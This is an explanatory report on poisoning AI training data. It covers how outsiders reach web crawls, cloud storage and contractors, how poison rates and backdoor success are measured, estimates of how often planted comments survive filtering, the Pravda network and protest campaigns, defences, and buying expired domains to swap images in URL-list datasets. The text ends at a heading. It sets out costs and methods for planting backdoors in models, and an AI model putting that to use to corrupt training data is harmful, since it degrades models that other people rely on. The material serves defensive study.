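# Data poisoning through cloud GPUs, web repositories and third-party contractors

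## How training data reaches a model and where outsiders can alter it

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, altering, relabelling or reordering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so whoever changes the examples can change the behaviour. This is a practical worry for large language models because their developers produce only a small part of the training data. The rest comes from websites, dataset publishers, hired annotators and users, and it often passes through storage and machines owned by still other companies. An entry point is any place along that path where an outsider can change the training data.

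### From a web page to a model

The owner of a hobbyist blog controls its posts and decides whether strangers can comment. If they can, anyone can add text to a page without breaking into the site.

A crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, then collects the page. Some developers run their own crawlers, but many rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus, come from Common Crawl, as do 100% of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. The crawler's operator chooses which pages to copy and when.

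The next step is curation. Software strips out menus and layout and keeps the plain text, usually including the comments. Filters then discard documents that are too short or too repetitive, that do not seem to be in English, or that a quality classifier scores poorly. The developer or the publisher of a ready-made dataset sets the thresholds. These filters judge form and do not check whether claims are true. They also make mistakes about form. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced pages generated by Nepenthes, a tool site owners use to trap unwelcome crawlers in a maze of machine-generated nonsense. Two of Common Crawl's crawls had captured 36 of these pages, and one turned up in FineWeb, whose language filter had scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985. This happened on the live web, though nobody has tied the page to a change in any model.

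The remaining text is stored in files in the cloud and sent over networks to the GPUs, the processors that do the training. The developer sets the access permissions, and the cloud company runs the disks, the network and often the GPUs. A stolen password or a carelessly set permission can give an outsider access to the files.

Pretraining, the first long training on a huge general corpus, needs no labels because the model learns to predict the next word of a text, such as a blog post, and the text already contains the answer. For an image model, someone has to attach the words "bicycle pump" to the photograph. Some customers hand all of the training to another company. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, treat this as a separate setting, in which the customer supplies the data, gets back a finished model, and can do little more than check its accuracy on examples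 kept out of training.

In post-training, the later stages that shape the model into an assistant, contractors write good answers for the model to imitate. They also judge which of two answers is better, producing preference data. The developer has to trust that these judgements are honest. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, considers post-training datasets easier to influence than the pretraining corpus because they are much smaller and narrower.

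Once the model is in use, users talk to it and may rate its replies. If a developer trains the next version on those conversations and ratings, the public is also supplying training data. The concern predates chatbots. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) listed classifiers that retrain on data collected during use among the targets of poisoning.

### Three routes and four techniques

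Outsiders have three main routes into this path: web repositories, rented cloud machines and contractors. Public feedback is a minor route that resembles the contractor route, except that the raters are not hired. Four techniques cover most of what an attacker could do on these routes.

| Technique | What the attacker does | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Content generation | Writes new material and waits for someone to collect it | Web repositories; contractors who write answers |
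| Perturbation injection | Makes small changes to existing examples, often too slight for a person to notice | Web images and shared datasets; contractors' deliveries; cloud storage |
| Man-in-the-middle substitution | Swaps data for an altered copy while it travels between machines | Rented cloud machines; downloads from web repositories |
| Feedback weaponisation | Rates answers dishonestly, so that training rewards the wrong behaviour | Contractors who rate answers; ordinary users |

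Content generation requires patience and an internet connection. Man-in-the-middle substitution requires a position on the network or control of a server, but little knowledge of machine learning. A developer can detect the substitution by checking the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, provided that the correct hash came from somewhere the attacker could not reach. This check does not detect a poisoned comment that was already in the file when the publisher computed the hash. It also does not protect a dataset that consists only of web addresses, because an attacker can buy an expired domain and serve new content from it.

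Attacks have happened on at least two of these routes. Cinà and colleagues describe Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its users in 2016, as a real case of poisoning. They also include a group of extremists' attempt to corrupt Google's image search by uploading pictures of wheeled ovens with an antisemitic caption, although this may have changed a search index more than a model. Hershkovitz considers attacks on the successive training stages of current language models plausible but still largely theoretical.

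### Measuring the poison

Suppose a developer trains a model to sort product reviews into positive and negative, using 10,000 reviews, 50 of which an attacker planted. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples or documents, in this case 50. The poison rate, written ε, is the share of all training data that is poisoned, in this case 50 / 10,000, or 0.5% of documents.

The poison rate depends on whether it is measured in documents or in tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). If the planted reviews average 40 tokens and the others average 200, the attacker controls 2,000 of 1,992,000 tokens. That is a poison rate of 0.1% by tokens, a fifth of the rate by documents.

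Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify any review containing a certain odd phrase as positive. The developer's testers add the phrase to 200 negative reviews, and the model classifies 180 of them as positive. The attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker intended, is 90%. An unpoisoned model would also misclassify some of those reviews, perhaps 10, so the 90% should be compared with 5%. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) define the measure a little more broadly, as an average of scores between 0 and 1, because an attack on generated text can partly succeed, as when a summary meant to be very insulting is only mildly so. Success rates from different experiments are therefore not always comparable.

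The inclusion probability is the chance that content an attacker tries to place ends up in the final training set. If an attacker posted 1,000 reviews and 50 reached the training set, the inclusion probability was 5%. Graf and colleagues express it as the product of three probabilities: that the attacker can put text on the page, that crawling and text extraction keep it, and that the filters do not remove it. An attacker who wants *n* poisoned documents in the training set has to attempt about *n*/*p* placements, where *p* is the inclusion probability.

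If the number of poisoned documents stays the same as a dataset grows, the poisoning rate falls. The same 50 reviews among 10 million documents are a rate of 0.0005%. Experiments on language models suggest that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than the rate.

### What attackers want from it

Some attackers want the model to perform badly overall, which Cinà and colleagues call indiscriminate poisoning. This is the easiest kind to notice because routine monitoring will usually reveal such a large drop in accuracy, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). A more careful attacker aims for an error on a chosen input. For example, the model might label one company's malware as safe but otherwise work as before.

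A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a particular word, pattern or circumstance. The odd phrase in the reviews above is a trigger. The model passes ordinary tests because they do not contain the trigger.

NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time. That seems too strict for language models. Fendley and colleagues describe attacks in which the trigger is a subject, such as a named politician, so any user who raises the subject sets off the backdoor without the attacker's involvement. The attack categories come from work on classifiers and fit text generators loosely. For example, when Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one aircraft maker over its rival, the result was neither a general failure nor quite a single wrong answer.

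### Two attacks that look similar

An attacker can also plant text that a model reads only when answering, for instance on a page that a chatbot retrieves during a search. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection when the text manipulates the model's behaviour. The planted text does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so its effect stops once the model no longer retrieves it. Poisoned training data does change the weights, and deleting the page after training does not undo that change.

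The same comment on the bicycle blog could affect a chatbot's answers through both training and search, if a training crawl copied it in March and the chatbot's search found it in April. It is hard to tell from one bad answer whether training or search caused it. Asking again with search switched off is a rough test.

The other related attack is model poisoning, in which the attacker directly alters a model's weights or training procedure, perhaps by publishing a tampered model for others to download. NIST and Fendley and colleagues both distinguish it from data poisoning. Hershkovitz at times uses "data poisoning" for all of these attacks, including the corruption of sources that a model consults when answering, so incident counts under the two definitions will not match. In practice, the distinction is less clear on rented machines, where an intruder could change the data before training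 or the weights afterwards. Only the change to the data is data poisoning.

### Why deliberate poison differs from random noise

Training data already contains many mistakes, and models tolerate a surprising number of them. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled handwritten digits for each correctly labelled one and still got accuracy above 90% on the test images. This worked largely because random labels spread evenly over ten digits, so about 10 of the 100 are correct by chance. With the clean label, that makes about 11 correct labels against about 10 for each wrong digit, which is a sufficient margin given enough data. An attacker can instead use the same wrong digit for every false label, so that two false labels for each clean one are enough to outnumber it.

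Language models tolerate gibberish too. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-type models on web text mixed with random tokens. The prediction loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20%. They argue that random strings and real text do not overlap, so what the model learns about the noise hardly affects its predictions for the text. Accuracy on later tasks also barely changed. With a linear classifier on top of the model, the average over four text-classification tasks was 71.2% after clean training and 71.3% after training with 20% random noise. When 5% of the data was noise from a narrow band of the vocabulary, the loss on clean text was lower than with 5% evenly spread noise, but the linear classifier's average fell to 69.8%. Accuracy did not fall when a small neural network replaced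 the linear classifier.

The same reasoning suggests why a backdoor can be so hard to detect. A rare trigger also hardly overlaps with real text, so the model can learn a wrong response to it and still perform almost as well on other inputs.

Many learning algorithms can still reach high accuracy when labels flip at random, at any flip rate safely below 50%, as Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) recall in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*. But if an adversary chooses the corrupted content, the error has a minimum that depends on the poison rate. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved this decades ago, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) restates their theorem.

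The argument is short. Imagine two candidate rules that agree everywhere except on a share *e* of inputs. Honest examples from the disputed region make up (1 − ε)*e* of the training data, with labels that follow the true rule. The adversary spends the whole poison rate ε on the same region, with labels that follow the false one. When (1 − ε)*e* = ε, the two sets are equally large and the learner cannot tell which rule is true. If it settles on the wrong one, it errs on a share

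*e* = ε / (1 − ε)

of inputs. With 10,000 examples and ε at 1%, the adversary's 100 examples cancel 100 honest ones, and the error the learner cannot rule out is about 1.01%.

This adversary can corrupt a random 1% of the examples. One who reads the whole dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt can raise the floor to 2ε, or 2% here. Someone who posts comments on web pages is closer to the weaker adversary. An intruder in a storage account is closer to the stronger one, which is a reason to worry about the cloud route even if far fewer people can use it.

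Even an error floor of 1% or 2% can matter, because it is an average over all inputs, and an attacker may only need the errors to fall on one malware file or one trigger phrase. Real algorithms can also have error rates well above the floor.

### From spam filters to support vector machines

The idea grew out of spam. In the early 2000s many people used Bayesian filters, which estimate from a user's own sorted mail how strongly each word points to spam. Spammers began to pad their messages with innocent words, a trick that became known as Bayesian poisoning. John Graham-Cumming presented two such attacks on the POPFile filter at a conference at MIT in 2004. He later wrote in Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) that one had failed and the other had worked but was impractical, because it took 10,000 messages to a single person to discover which words would get through.

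Much of this padding helped a message past a filter that had already finished training, which is not poisoning in today's sense. In the same year, other researchers came closer to poisoning by also putting padded spam into the training mail. In one of their tests, the share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67%. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack later, to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms.

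By 2008, researchers could make the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. Mason (2008) shared the result in *interesting paper*, a post to the filter's mailing list, and remarked that spammers did not seem to be using such attacks. There is still a gap between the attacks that work in tests and those that people carry out.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) introduced a way to compute poisoned data. The researchers noted that an attacker usually cannot access a training database directly but can often supply new data to it, for example by submitting files to a public malware collection. They attacked a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. They trained it on 100 images of two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, and added a single poisoned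 image, which began as a copy of a 7 with the label 1. They adjusted the image's pixels step by step, each time in the direction that most increased the error of the retrained classifier.

In the runs Biggio and colleagues show, that one image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than the false label did before the image was adjusted. The image was one of 101 training examples, or about 1%, so the increase in error was at least ten times the theoretical minimum. The training set was tiny, and the attacker was assumed to know all of it, an assumption the researchers called generally unrealistic.

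They also added the image to the training set themselves. An outsider would have to get it past a crawler and a developer's filters, a cloud account's permissions, or a contractor's quality checks. Graf and colleagues measured whether poisoned data gets in separately from its effect on the model, and any claim about poisoning needs to address both.

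## Publishing content for crawlers to collect

Content generation is the least technical way to poison training data. The attacker publishes text or images and waits for crawlers to copy them. But most web content never reaches a training set, and the attacker usually cannot find out which content did.

Some attackers post on other people's pages, for instance in comment sections, and others build whole websites. Researchers have used a simulation to estimate how likely the comment approach is to succeed. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites whose main audience may be machines, is a large real example of the website approach.

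### How many comments survive

Graf and colleagues estimate the inclusion probability with a method they call HALFLIFE. They first asked how many pages let strangers write on them. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl, they found signs of a comment system on 3.4%.

To test whether comments survive text extraction, they replaced real comments in the saved pages with poisoned question-and-answer pairs of about 37 words. They then ran the extraction software used to build Dolma 3 and DCLM. The software kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments and removed the rest along with menus and other clutter.

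The Dolma 3 filters removed far more. Simple rules on length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages that contained a comment. A language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left, so about 5.5% passed all three.

| Step | Share that passes | Left from 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment system | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
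| The page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The inclusion probability is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues set the attacker's target at 250 documents because that many were enough to plant a backdoor in an earlier experiment. At this rate, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents included.

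### What the 0.13% is a probability of

If an attacker tries to leave one poisoned comment on a random page from those that Common Crawl has copied, there is a 0.13% chance that the page ends up in the finished training set with the comment still in it. This is a probability per attempt, not the share of the corpus that is poisoned. An attacker who makes 190,000 attempts gets about 250 poisoned documents into the training set, regardless of the corpus's size. In a corpus of a billion documents, that would be a poison rate of 0.000025% by documents.

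Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3 and conclude that comments could affect more data than all of Wikipedia. That would require an attacker to comment on every page in the crawl that allows it. Even then, the percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and the 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering.

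The work is also lighter than 190,000 attempts would suggest, because only about 6,300 of them would involve posting anything. Most end at a page with nowhere to comment.

On the other hand, the estimate favors the attacker in its assumptions about posting, which the researchers only simulated. To avoid harming live websites and their users, they posted comments only to test sites on their own machines, with default settings, and those comments appeared in the extracted text. They assumed that any real page with a comment system would also accept the comment, but a saved copy of a page does not show whether the site has a spam filter or a moderator who deletes junk. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accept them from people without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, and they survived filtering as often as the others, the inclusion probability would fall to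 about 0.03% and the 250 documents would take over 800,000 attempts.

The filtering figures come from one developer's published pipeline, and another developer's filters could be stricter or looser. The 0.13% is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Better writing does not seem to help the attacker. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the poisoned comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier versions had passed the filters, but the pass rate did not rise significantly. Real comments passed only slightly more often than poisoned ones (7.2% against 5.5%). This is probably because the filters score whole pages. A 37-word comment under a long article hardly changes the page's score, so whether it passes depends mostly on the article.

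### Why advertisements fail

Buying advertisements is unlikely to get an attacker's text into Common Crawl, although it looks like an easier way to put text on thousands of other people's pages. An advertising network fills a slot only when a visitor's browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run them. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders.

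Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again in a full browser. Most advertising slots now filled, but 76% of them held a separate embedded page, whose text the browser keeps apart from the page around it. Another 5.6% did put text into the page itself, but none of that text came from an advertiser. It was all either topic links that Google generates for unsold slots or stray code. Advertising networks isolate advertisements for their own reasons, and the protection for training data is a side effect.

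### Which poison survives rewriting

Some developers now have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects four kinds of poison. For each kind, they had a model paraphrase about 250 to 300 poisoned documents in the style of Wikipedia.

Strings of random characters, meant to make a model answer with gibberish, survived in 1.2% of documents, and text that teaches a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. Claims that one company is better than its rival survived in 65.3%. Another type of poison was meant to make a model answer harmful requests whenever a trigger appears. Its harmful content survived in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%.

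Rewriting therefore seems to be a decent defence against backdoors with odd-looking triggers but a poor one against opinions, because a good paraphrase preserves the claims in the original text. This favours attackers who want to spread a point of view, which is the aim of most real campaigns.

### The Pravda network

In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. VIGINUM called it Portal Kombat, but most later reports call it Pravda. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network has about 150 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day. The sites copy their articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots,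 study finds* (2025).

Few people read the network's sites. The Decoder found that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, argued in February 2025 that the network was aimed at chatbots more than at people. It called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). The inference is reasonable, but automated copying can also produce a lot of unread text even when nobody is targeting chatbots.

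A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers. Many accounts of this test said the network had corrupted training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) makes that claim in its headline, but the passage it quotes from NewsGuard is about "retrieved data", meaning pages a chatbot looks up while answering. The Alliance for Securing Democracy likewise stated as fact that the articles end up in the training data of major chatbots, which NewsGuard's test could not have shown.

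### Deliberate grooming or a lack of better sources

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed both the number and the explanation. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), most of which treated the claim as unverified or disputed. Almost all of these citations came from Copilot.

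They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for choosing obscure questions that get around safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it. They attributed the Pravda citations to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. Their test included three questions about well-known false claims and ten about narrow ones, and the Pravda citations came almost entirely from the narrow questions. They argued that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of question.

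That last step is doubtful. Grooming explains why the pages exist, and a data void explains why a chatbot picks one of them, so both can be true. Lawfare describes some chatbot errors as unintended and others as the result of deliberate corruption. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may have been targeting data voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could do this, but think it would publish mainly on niche subjects, while Pravda copies everything. However, copying everything also covers the niche subjects, without extra effort.

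The choice of questions explains much of the gap between 5% and 33%. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites push and mainstream outlets ignore. The models repeated contested or false claims in 70% and 71% of the relevant answers. Mistral stated the claims it repeated as fact 48% of the time, and Claude 28%. Such percentages depend on the questions as much as on the chatbot, so they don't show how often ordinary users see Russian claims.

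*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a much larger study, collected 18,263 answers to election questions from four AI assistants around Latvia's parliamentary election. When the question was in Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network made up 1% of the citations to these sources, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids cannot be the whole explanation either. The answers were generally factual.

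### Training or live search

Dates are often the best clue to how a false claim reached a chatbot. In August 2026, GDI asked Mistral whether Russia had taken a certain Ukrainian village, and some of its eight answers were yes and others no. Russian state media had first claimed the village's capture in July, so a model finished before then could not have learned the claim in training. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a similar case from the US midterm elections. A fake video about a Senate candidate appeared on October 20, 2026, and by November 2 Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated its falsehoods, much too soon for the claims to have passed through a crawl, a filter and a training run.

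*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, is the best evidence on whether Pravda reaches models through training data. By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages, up from 37 a year earlier. Crawlers do collect the network's text, then, but 40,000 pages would be only 0.002% of a single monthly crawl, which holds roughly two billion.

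DFRLab wanted to know whether a model had memorised any of it. Its method was to give Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and see whether the model continued it word for word. This could not work for Pravda, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. The tests on other operations gave mixed results:

- The model completed an article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost verbatim. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.
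- A site from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, had nearly 10,000 archived pages, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them.
- Several pages from Glassbridge, a group of pro-China sites, were empty in the archive, because they load their text with scripts. Press releases on the same sites use plain pages, and the model could recite one of those.

DFRLab concludes that someone has "already" compromised training data. This is fair for RT, at least in the sense that the model learned a piece of propaganda, though its training data may also have included copies of the article from other sites. For Pravda, the audit shows only that the pages reached the archive. The Doppelgänger result is a reason not to assume that a model learned from them, although a model can learn from a page without being able to recite it.

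Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* reports far higher numbers, with almost two million Pravda documents in Common Crawl for 2024 alone. These numbers call for caution because the count begins in 2013, long before the network is known to have started, and two thirds of the documents are in Ukrainian or Slovak, languages in which long-established newspapers use the name Pravda. Brandizzi judged only 2.68% of the documents to be hardcore propaganda.

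The evidence is stronger that state media in general can reach a model through training. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. It found long shared passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Given the first ten words of a phrase typical of this material, commercial models completed it 3% to almost 10% of the time. In the next test, which did not involve live search, the researchers trained an open model further on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the phrase test on newer models and found substantially higher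 completion rates.

Waight and colleagues compare this to data poisoning but think the effect on models has so far been unintentional. China writes its propaganda for people. An operation aimed at models would have to match the volume of text that a large state has built up over many years, unless it chose a subject or language with little competing text.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, the multilingual version of FineWeb, and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. In English the share was only 0.19% in 2025, but the proportion of English state-media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. (The 93% includes Voice of America, which moved into the controlled group in 2025 in the classification the paper uses. With the 2022 classification,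 the figure is 82%.) The most recent jump happened mainly because independent outlets began to block crawlers, so propaganda's share of a training set can grow even if nobody publishes more of it.

### Poison Fountain and other protests

Some people poison data because they object to AI. Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead crawlers to an almost endless supply of faulty computer code. The project's stated aim, quoted by Futurism, is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which it justifies by saying that AI endangers humanity. A member told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies.

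This attack is meant to work through training. Faulty code hidden from visitors does little against a chatbot's live search, but a model trained on enough of it might write worse programs. Futurism noted that it was unclear how many sites would join and whether AI companies could easily filter the material out. No figures have appeared on either question or on damage to any model. The closest thing to a measurement for protests of this kind is the single page from the Nepenthes crawler trap that reached FineWeb.

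By August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a growing movement to corrupt AI models. Artists' tools such as Nightshade, which alter images, have a similar purpose. The best-documented success is that of a Reddit group that had gained 46,000 followers since January. Its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies in June 2026, and for a while the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated the claim. The false answer appeared in a search summary, concerned an event from the same summer, and later disappeared, all of which is consistent with the summary drawing on live search results, although AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) presents it as data poisoning. The posts may also have entered a training crawl, but the crawl would also contain a great many pages that show the president alive.

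Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the posts were obviously satire. Human readers can tell, but the usual filters for training data do not check for satire.

| Campaign | Evidence of an effect through live search | Evidence of an effect through training |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Yes: chatbots cited its sites | About 40,000 English pages in Common Crawl; no test of a model yet |
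| Chinese state media | Not part of the study by Waight and colleagues | Yes: text in training data, memorised phrases and a training test, probably without intent |
| Poison Fountain | None reported | None reported |
| Reddit group | Yes: one false search summary, since corrected | None reported |

### Defences against published poison

Most filters give one score to a whole page, so a poisoned comment can pass because the article above it is good. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software should recognise comments and either drop them or filter them separately. Dropping them is simple and would close this entry point, but it would throw away a lot of ordinary conversation, including the main content of discussion forums. Filtering them separately keeps more text, but the filter still has to distinguish sincere recommendations from planted ones.

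Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post, and watching for repetitive comments. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could do more than appeals to thousands of site owners.

A developer can also give sources different weights. Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. The simplest option for a whole website is to exclude it. *TildeOpen LLM (2026)* describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from the training data. They knew of no earlier model that had filtered out state propaganda in this way.

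Lists of bad domains miss a lot of propaganda because the same text also appears on other sites. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from a known government or news domain. CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network* counted more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, which can lend the sites credibility and lead crawlers to them. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A domain blocklist missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda, partly because mainstream sites carried it too. Classifying the text itself with language models worked better. The best model scored 0.73, where 1 means no misses or false alarms, but smaller models often mistook pages about a propaganda claim for pages that supported it.

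GDI saw the same limit in live search. When it blocked 191 sites, the number of Claude's answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to 1. The number that agreed with the claim changed little, from 10 to 13, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

The remaining defence compares successive crawls. If a page was the same for three years and then gained a comment that praises one airline, the comment is more suspicious than the article. Graf and colleagues propose flagging such changes but do not test the method, and on its own it would flag every honest new comment. It would be more useful if it also checked for similar text that appeared on many unrelated pages between the same two crawls.

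Comparing whole domains is easier. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy) provides counts by domain for 96 crawls, which show normal growth. A site that goes from 37 archived pages to 40,000 in a year stands out without anyone having to read it. An attacker can respond by growing a site slowly or by spreading the same articles over many new domains. The Pravda network already uses well over a hundred domains.

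## Changing web datasets after they have been vetted

An attacker who posts comments has to guess which pages a crawler will copy and a filter will keep. Once a dataset is public, anyone can read the list of what is in it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways an outsider could still change the data at that stage. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes what a web address serves after the dataset's maintainers have checked it. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker makes a short-lived malicious edit just before a scheduled snapshot copies the page. The researchers measured how feasible both attacks were but did not poison any public dataset.

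### Lists of addresses and snapshots

Many of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses rather than collections of images. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses, each with a caption for the image found there. To train on it, people run a program that downloads whatever is at each address. Publishing a list avoids the expense of hosting several hundred terabytes of images, as well as the copyright and privacy problems of distributing other people's pictures.

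Users download the images after the maintainers have seen them, perhaps years later. In between, whoever controls an image's web address can put a different picture there. The caption stays the same because it is part of the published list.

Other datasets are snapshots, which are complete copies of a site at a certain time. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live pages and offers regular snapshots instead, so developers train on those. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training data of BERT, an influential early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a larger text dataset. Everyone who downloads a snapshot gets the same text, even if Wikipedia changes afterwards. But the snapshot also preserves any false sentence that was on a page when the page was copied, even if an editor deleted the sentence a minute later.

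### Buying expired domains

The holder of a domain name pays for it year by year. If the payments stop, anyone can register the name and decide what every old address on it serves. Criminals already do this for other purposes, such as buying the lapsed domains of defunct banks and using expired domains to spread malware or take over email accounts.

To find out how much training data was open to this, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets, from two data centres, in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They counted it as buyable if a registrar was also offering it for sale, and left out domains that resellers were holding for a higher price. These are the results for five of the datasets:

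| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Images on expired domains | Images buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
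| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones have them too. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day it was released, while they were still working on the paper. About 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. Its maintainers took nearly a year to collect the images, and some domains from early in that period expired before they finished.

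The paper's best-known figure is that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. This estimate uses prices from July 2023 and assumes that the attacker buys the domains with the lowest cost per image first. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 images. The $60 covers one year, so an attacker who wants to reach later downloads has to keep paying. The estimate also counts images with any caption. An attacker who needs particular captions has fewer domains to choose from and would probably pay more per image.

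### How often people download the lists

A replaced image only affects people who download the dataset after the replacement. Some of these lists were already several years old, so nobody may have still been downloading from them. To check, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged the requests for a year from August 2022. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, which download programs skip.

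About 15 million requests a month arrived, and many of these had nothing to do with the datasets. The researchers counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each of the six. At least half of that visitor's requests also had to be for images in the dataset. By this test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. (They give the period as six months in one place and twelve in another.)

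This is good evidence that the visitors were downloading the datasets. Most people who downloaded one of them, Conceptual 12M, requested its images in the order of the published list, and that order is random, so it is hard to think of another explanation. The count is probably too low, because it misses anyone who spread a download over several internet addresses or used only part of a list. People often build smaller collections from the billion-image datasets. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. The logs do not record how many of the downloads led to a trained model, or whether anybody used that model for something important.

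### Redirecting one image with 1,000 replacements

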